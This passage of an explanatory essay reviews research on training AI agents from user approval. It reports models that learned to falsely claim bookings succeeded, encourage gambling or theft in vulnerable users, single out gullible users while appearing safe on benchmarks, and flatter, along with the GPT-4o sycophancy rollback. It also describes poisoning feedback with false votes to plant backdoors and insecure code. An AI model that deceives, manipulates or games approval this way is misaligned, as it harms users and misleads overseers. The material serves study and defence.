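During the runs, only 20% of the accepted conversations had succeeded. In the other 80%, the customer had thanked the agent even though it had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent didn't complete the task, and the customer replied, "C'est parfait." The reader correctly scored this reply as full approval, with 99% confidence, but the customer was wrong to approve.

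The larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4%, and its score on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. The smaller model's exam score fell from 21% to 15%. However, scores also fell when the models learned from true outcomes, to 13% for both. About three quarters of the lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often. The larger model trained on these lessons improved on airline tasks, from 28% to 35%, but dropped from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. Even a perfect judge can narrow an agent's abilities if the agent's successes come mostly from one kind of work. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were three runs per condition and none without training.

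### How far to trust simulated users

Kongsilp's users were all programs, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop shopper, including how often it would give up politely. The collapses show what can happen when an agent learns from such reactions, but not how often real shoppers would cause them.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative and gave more information upfront. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, whereas people pushed back. The models also rated the agent more generously, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with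 each other scored 92.7.

Real customers might therefore thank an agent for fewer failures than Kongsilp's did, so the 80% figure may be too high. But real customers can't see the database either. Zhou and colleagues found that people's opinions of a conversation had little to do with whether the database ended up in the expected state. That supports Kongsilp's main point, but it also raises doubts about the benchmark, which can mark a reasonable alternative solution as a failure.

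*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success on τ-bench's retail tasks also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did better with simulated customers than with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Kongsilp used one model to play the customer throughout, so the choice of simulator can't explain the differences between judges, but these findings are another reason not to assume the exact percentages would hold for real customers.

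Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. Another suggestion is to learn from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. A polite shopper who buys nothing would no longer count as a success, and some failures that the customer couldn't see would eventually be discovered. The drawback is the delay. If a customer thanks an agent for a flight change it never made, and the agent trains every night, it could learn from that failure as a success for weeks before the customer gets to the airport and discovers the mistake.

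## When agents learn to win approval

The simulated customers who thanked Kongsilp's agents for failed work were honestly mistaken. Training on their thanks could teach an agent to cause more such mistakes, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned approval. An agent can earn approval with flattery, concealment or pressure as well as with good work. *Gameable feedback* is approval that an agent can get by influencing the person instead of serving them.

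Suppose a hotel's booking system is down, and the agent can reply "The booking failed" or "Your room is booked." Users can't see the system, so 30% approve of the honest reply and 80% approve of the false one. Before training, the agent gives the false reply 1% of the time. The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the distance from the original model, has a known solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

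With β = 0.1, the odds of the false reply rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the agent ends up giving it 60% of the time. The formula doesn't take into account whether the guest has a room. The agent can learn to give the false reply without anyone rewarding lying on purpose and without planning to lie, as long as the reply comes up occasionally and scores well.

### Four simulated settings

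Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and put it in four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted to gamble, drink, steal or hurt someone | Encourage it |
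| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Each round of training had four steps:

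1. The model replied to users in situations that another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on these labels with KTO and started again with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to replace the stock before anyone noticed. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also became much more harmful after this training.

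### Singling out the users who can be influenced

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, and users who didn't. The model could read character notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

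To see why, suppose that 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 0.9 and honest advice 0.3, while the other 98% rate encouragement 0.1 and honest advice 0.7. A model that treats everyone alike does best by being honest, which earns an average rating of 0.692, against 0.116 for encouraging everyone. But a model that can tell the users apart earns 0.704 by encouraging the 2% and being honest with the rest. Training favours this policy, although it raises the average by only 0.012, which a developer could easily overlook.

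The model could learn from irrelevant notes too. In one version, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than when the notes called people gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful. In another version, users of both kinds opened with the same message, and the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

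Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. In therapy conversations, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

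Standard tests missed much of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason. When only 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't remove the harm in therapy conversations. The models' written reasoning was no more reliable as a warning, because in it they nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

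### What the simulated users show

These experiments show that a common kind of training can teach an agent to find and exploit gameable users if any exist, but not how many real users are gameable, which Williams and colleagues don't claim to know. Some details of the setup also made harm more likely. The booking tool always failed, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets afterwards. That left an honest agent with little to offer, and may have prompted some of the trained agent's attempts to talk people out of booking. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

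Every conversation in the simulation also received a rating. Real users react far less often, so a model would probably need much more data to single out 2% of them. But a deployed assistant may have years of notes about its users, whereas a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

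### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made it noticeably sycophantic at a time when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were supportive but disingenuous. In a longer post on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

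The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that thumbs ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

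OpenAI's tests before the launch gave little warning. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But in A/B tests, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Those tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Because the model had also been trained to get thumbs-up ratings, flattery that worked in training would also have helped it pass.

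The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. It still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it didn't promise to stop training on it. Cursor, too, was still training on live reactions in 2026.

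### What real users reward

Meta's experiment with heart reactions provides more detail about training on real approval, though it didn't measure flattery or deception. Han and colleagues gave hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and the safety score fell at both. They write in the paper's summary that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

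Both versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to influence. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so a cheerful answer could score equally well whether it was right or wrong. The change in tone may itself matter, since *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models tuned for warmth gave more wrong answers when users stated a belief.

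Making a model more sycophantic doesn't necessarily make people like it more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a study in which 398 people discussed policy with GPT-5.4-mini or got its feedback on their emails. The model was given four different sets of instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. Accuracy was 81.9% for an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Participants in the study found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

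If developers used these ratings as a reward, training would push a model away from the objective version, but not clearly toward more flattery than the default. With about 50 people per version in each study, a small preference for flattery could have gone unnoticed. The participants may also have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its accuracy, in which case a more tactful version might have been both accurate and popular.

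Comparisons of real answers suggest that people's preference for agreement depends on the kind of claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the preferred answer agreed more with the user 28.4% of the time and less 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. Some of that gap is reasonable, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with a correct claim. But for moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points. In two sets of comparisons by recruited annotators, it was 3.4 and −2.3 points. A reward model trained on the public votes might therefore learn to favor answers that side with users who are in the wrong, although the study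 didn't train one to test this.

There is also evidence that approval isn't the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

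A model's sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that its developers trained it on gameable feedback. Researchers also disagree about how to measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers doesn't separate how strongly a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Yang and colleagues studied published training recipes, not systems that learn repeatedly from their own users, so their results don't contradict what happened at Meta and OpenAI.

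### Judging after the outcome is known

An agent gains less from a false promise if users rate it after finding out what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

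They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of the outcome. In both cases, a language model played the customer. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to say that products had features they lacked. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
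|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test based on immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between the two. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome helps because it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Even an inaccurate simulation therefore gives the assistant no reason to mislead. However, the people in the test chose among invented products, and a missing feature is easy to discover. Someone persuaded to start smoking might still be pleased a week later, so the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear.

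Where a system records the outcome, developers can check it without asking the user. A booking agent can't win a reward by claiming success if the reward depends on the booking record. But if the check only penalises failed bookings, an agent can still score well by talking people out of booking, so developers should count how many of the original requests it fulfilled. Many conversations, including most therapy sessions, leave no such record.

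### Weaker optimisation, separate judges and audits

Developers can also train less hard on approval. In the hotel example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would hold the false reply to 2.7% instead of 60%. But a rare reply that users prefer because it is better would also rise only from 1% to 2.7%. At Meta, the lower weight on hearts avoided the repetitive goodbyes, although the share of replies containing "bye" still rose from 0.72% to 2.0%, compared with 2.8% at the higher weight. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

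Using a separate model to interpret feedback, as Kongsilp did, protects the judge from the agent's training but doesn't stop the agent from influencing the user. Williams and colleagues also used separate judges, which could read the agent's replies and veto conversations, but the booking agent learned behaviour that the judges let through. A judge can also introduce sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with judges told to play those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect.

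Audits need to look at users separately to catch harm aimed at a few of them. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Auditors can instead send the same request with different user profiles and compare the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar with 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points when a matching profile was placed directly before the request. This result shows that such comparisons can detect a difference, but not that training on feedback caused it.

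The favourite-colour experiment suggests that this method can fail because auditors may not think to vary the detail that matters. Auditors can also read the conversations that earned the most approval in training, where successful manipulation should be concentrated. Williams and colleagues found that language models could recognise when an agent openly encouraged harm in such conversations, but often missed subtler steering in the booking and advice settings, so people would have to read some of them too. Outside auditors would need the developer to give them access to these conversations.

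## When users give false feedback on purpose

Users can influence an agent by giving feedback they know to be false. Some exaggerate to get their own way, some are trolling, and some practise *feedback poisoning*, which means giving false feedback to change how a model behaves towards other people.

| | What the person does | What they gain | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Overstates a real preference | A shared model closer to their own taste | An account and some idea of how the developer combines feedback |
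| Trolling | Calls good answers bad, or bad ones good | Amusement | An account |
| Feedback poisoning | Repeatedly rewards one false or harmful output | Sales, political influence, or a security hole in other people's code | One or more accounts, and a model that will sometimes produce the output |

A user who praises a model for breaking its safety rules usually means it, but the praise can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real log of such praise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. Users who don't know that their ratings affect anyone else have no reason to exaggerate them.

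### Trolls in chatbot feedback

In 2016, trolls deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to behave badly. In a sample of the public's messages to Meta's BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers rated 31% as poor quality and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate.

These figures come from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which also tested ways of filtering out trolls. The researchers trained a small model to tell safe messages from offensive ones, using about 200 messages and labels from simulated users. Helpers labelled every message correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all as safe.

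To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the rest. They could then drop the labels that disagreed, drop every user who disagreed too often, or combine the two. The table shows how often the final model was wrong:

| What the researchers removed | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
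|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two worked best against ordinary trolls, because someone who gives one false label has usually given others. But only 54% of the data this filter removed was false. These filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls, because nobody else in the data had labelled similar messages correctly and the filters had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. Someone who poisons feedback on a subject that few other users ask about has the same advantage.

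### From planted data to ordinary votes

Early research on poisoning assumed that attackers could do more than vote. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added false preference pairs to public datasets that developers use for training, to make a model mention a company or cause, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. When these pairs made up 1–5% of the data, the reward model on average favoured the planted answers 80–95% of the time over the ones people had originally preferred. An attacker would have to write at least one answer in each pair and get the pairs into the dataset, which a chatbot user can't do. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes other work in which an attack on human-feedback training needed to poison at least 5% of the data, an amount the researchers behind that work thought might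 be impractical.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, showed that attackers could exploit the feedback users give to a coding assistant. Some assistants learn from users' corrections to suggested code, so a malicious user can submit false corrections for the model to learn. The researchers built a local system around a small code model and planted *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue. One backdoor made the model suggest an outdated and insecure connection method, another made it advertise a rival software library, and a third made it recommend a library with a misspelled name that an attacker could register.

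Nine malicious examples among 85,082 made the backdoors work in 21–69% of attempts. If each malicious account gave as much feedback as an ordinary one, an attacker would need about ten accounts for every 100,000 users who share their data. With so few malicious examples, the effect disappeared after further training on clean data but came back when the researchers repeated the attack. When 1% of the examples were malicious, two of the three backdoors still worked over 90% of the time after four rounds of training on clean data.

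Sun and colleagues also attacked a system that didn't retrain its model but stored users' corrections and showed them to the model when someone made a similar request. Malicious instructions in the stored corrections sometimes affected the code that other users received. A memory that serves only one user avoids this risk.

### What one user's votes can change

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even less access. Their attacker can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but the model writes every answer. They simulated the attacker's votes, mixed them with ordinary preference data and trained open models with 7 billion parameters. In the standard test, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The votes promoted claims about things that don't exist, false financial news, or code that skips a standard security check on web connections.

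The researchers tested the trained model in two ways. They asked it to choose between a sound answer and the poisoned one, and they asked open questions without offering any options:

| What the votes promoted | Chose the poisoned option | Gave it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 51–65%, up from 5% | Hardly ever |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Hardly ever |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

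A model choosing at random between two options would pick the poisoned one half the time. The 51% and 53% therefore suggest that the model no longer favored either option, while the 80.7% shows that it clearly favored the false news. The model was already unreliable on financial questions before the attack.

Open answers matter more to people who use chatbots, and false facts appeared in them only when a very large share of the examples was poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do, such as write insecure code, than to teach it something new. The code result is therefore the most worrying, although it covers only one kind of insecure code.

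The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Ordinary votes were mostly about other subjects, so they did little to cancel the false ones. Hillel and colleagues didn't test millions of votes, but if the result holds at that scale, a large user base protects the model less than developers might expect.

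The experiment also differs from a deployed system in that the models were small, and nobody filtered the votes or limited how many one person could cast. The main results used KTO, which trains directly on approval and disapproval, whereas Meta trained a reward model on its users' reactions and combined it with scores for helpfulness and safety. With DPO, the researchers report effects of 11% in forced choices and 5% in open answers. These are much smaller than the KTO results, though the researchers call them comparable. They also got GPT-5, a far stronger model, to produce the false statements 43% of the time, so an attacker could probably obtain answers to vote for, but they didn't train GPT-5 on the votes. The study shows that votes alone can teach a small model a harmful habit. It doesn't show whether one user could do this to a commercial model, because the researchers didn't test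 the full attack on a commercial system, though they say they have contacted major providers.

### Why the median discourages exaggeration

Exaggeration is a problem when many people share one model and the developer has to combine what they want. Suppose five users want summaries of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 sentences. The mean is 4.8. If the user who wants 10 asks for 36 instead, the mean rises to 10.

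The median is 4 sentences whether the last user asks for 10 or 30. That user could lower it by asking for fewer than 4, but that would move it further from what they want. Nobody else can gain by lying either. A rule with this property is called *strategyproof*. The median is strategyproof here because the options lie on a line and each user prefers lengths closer to the one they want most.

Most choices between answers aren't that simple. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who judge answers on several features, each with their own weights. In one example, Anna cares only about accuracy and Ben only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both people are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If Anna pretends to dislike friendliness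 as much as she likes accuracy, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Anna gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

They prove that two existing training methods reward this kind of lie. With one of them, a single strategic person can, in the worst case, reduce everyone's average satisfaction almost to zero by exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about.

### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best policy would give, where *k* is the number of people, or 1% with 100 people. The proof relies on a classic result about voting. Without further assumptions, a strategyproof method must in effect either follow one fixed person, whom everyone else may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

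To get a better result, the researchers settle for a method that is nearly strategyproof. It estimates each person's weights from their comparisons and takes the median for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

$$\text{gain from lying}\;\lesssim\;\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of quality}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

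Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each person. κ is larger when those comparisons leave more doubt about the possible policies, and κ* is larger when they leave more doubt about the best policy. Quadrupling the comparisons per person halves the limit on what a liar can gain. Adding people reduces the first part of the quality loss but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

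Live feedback fits these conditions badly. Most users react only a few times, so n is small. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses what people compare, but chatbot users write their own prompts, which Hillel and colleagues' attacker exploits. Finally, the method requires that a model can have any combination of features, such as more friendliness with no loss of accuracy. The evidence that models tuned for warmth make more mistakes suggests this isn't always possible.

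Another option is to ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that people gain nothing by exaggerating if the system counts only which side each person takes on each question. Under one such rule, the system answers every question the way a randomly chosen person would. They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to a rule of this kind if people answer consistently and the training questions resemble the ones the system gets in use. The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes each person's weight in advance, but live users can increase theirs by voting more often.

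This rule can hurt minorities. Suppose nine users slightly enjoy jokes about illness, gaining 1 each, and the jokes harm a tenth user by 20. The jokes do more harm than good overall, but the vote is nine to one in favour. In theory, the loss from choosing people at random has no limit. On four sets of real preferences, including 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited, because these populations didn't combine weak majorities with strongly opposed minorities. They also describe a method that limits how much any one person can lose, though it lowers the average benefit by some amount. But people might then exaggerate how much they would lose.

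A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping matters of taste in each user's own settings. The user who wants ten-sentence summaries can then have them without changing anyone else's, and gains nothing by asking for 30.

### Defences and the people they silence

The simplest defence is to limit each user's influence. If an account could contribute only five votes on any one subject, someone who wanted to cast 100 false votes would need 20 accounts. This should affect few honest users, who seldom vote on the same subject many times, although it would reduce the influence of an expert who keeps correcting the same mistake. An attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, which also defeats the median. If the user who wants ten sentences opens four more accounts and asks for ten from each, the median becomes ten. Accounts on free services cost almost nothing. In 2024,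 a year of GitHub Copilot cost about $100, so ten accounts would have cost about $1,000, and Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could resell them afterwards.

Developers could also require several independent users to agree before they train on a claim. Those users would have to actively support the claim, because on an obscure subject there may be nobody else to object. But this rule would exclude honest corrections from people who speak a rare language or do unusual work. Users who agree can also be wrong. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that people's errors aren't independent, and that a majority may share the same bias or reward the same flattery. Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked the agent for failed work, would have agreed with one another.

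Trust scores give more weight to users who seem reliable, so the result depends on how the developer defines reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability together with the "true" preference, which assumes that a true preference exists. If people's preferences differ, a consistent minority could look unreliable. Ju and colleagues' filters carry a similar risk. Suppose members of a community use a word among themselves that outsiders consider an insult, and they correctly label their messages as safe. A filter trained mostly on outsiders' labels would not distinguish them from gaslight trolls.

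*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring how consistently each person answers, for example when a question is repeated later or reworded. This is fairer to minorities, but a determined attacker can be perfectly consistent. It also requires repeated questions, which ordinary users have little reason to answer. Ju and colleagues mention another option, letting trusted users review suspicious feedback, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism. How fairly minorities were treated would then depend on who the reviewers were.

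Anomaly detection has done poorly so far. Sun and colleagues tested three detectors on data in which 1% of the examples were malicious. In one test, a detector caught 43.7% of the malicious examples but also flagged 45.1% of the honest ones, which is slightly worse than discarding examples at random. Another detector discarded only 2.2% of the honest examples but caught at most about 3% of the malicious ones. These detectors looked at the content of each example, and Sun and colleagues suggest looking at the accounts as well. A sudden series of votes on one obscure subject might be easier to spot than a single odd vote.

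General tests before release are also likely to miss poisoning. Poisoning hardly changed scores on a broad knowledge test in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the cue. Developers could instead look for subjects that received unusually concentrated feedback and compare the old and new models on those.

Checking the approved answer before training on it would be better still. A security scanner can reject insecure code however many people voted for it, and among open answers, votes had the clearest effect on code. This kind of check is also fairer to minorities, because it doesn't depend on who voted or how many others agreed. But it can't settle matters of taste or claims that no reliable source covers.
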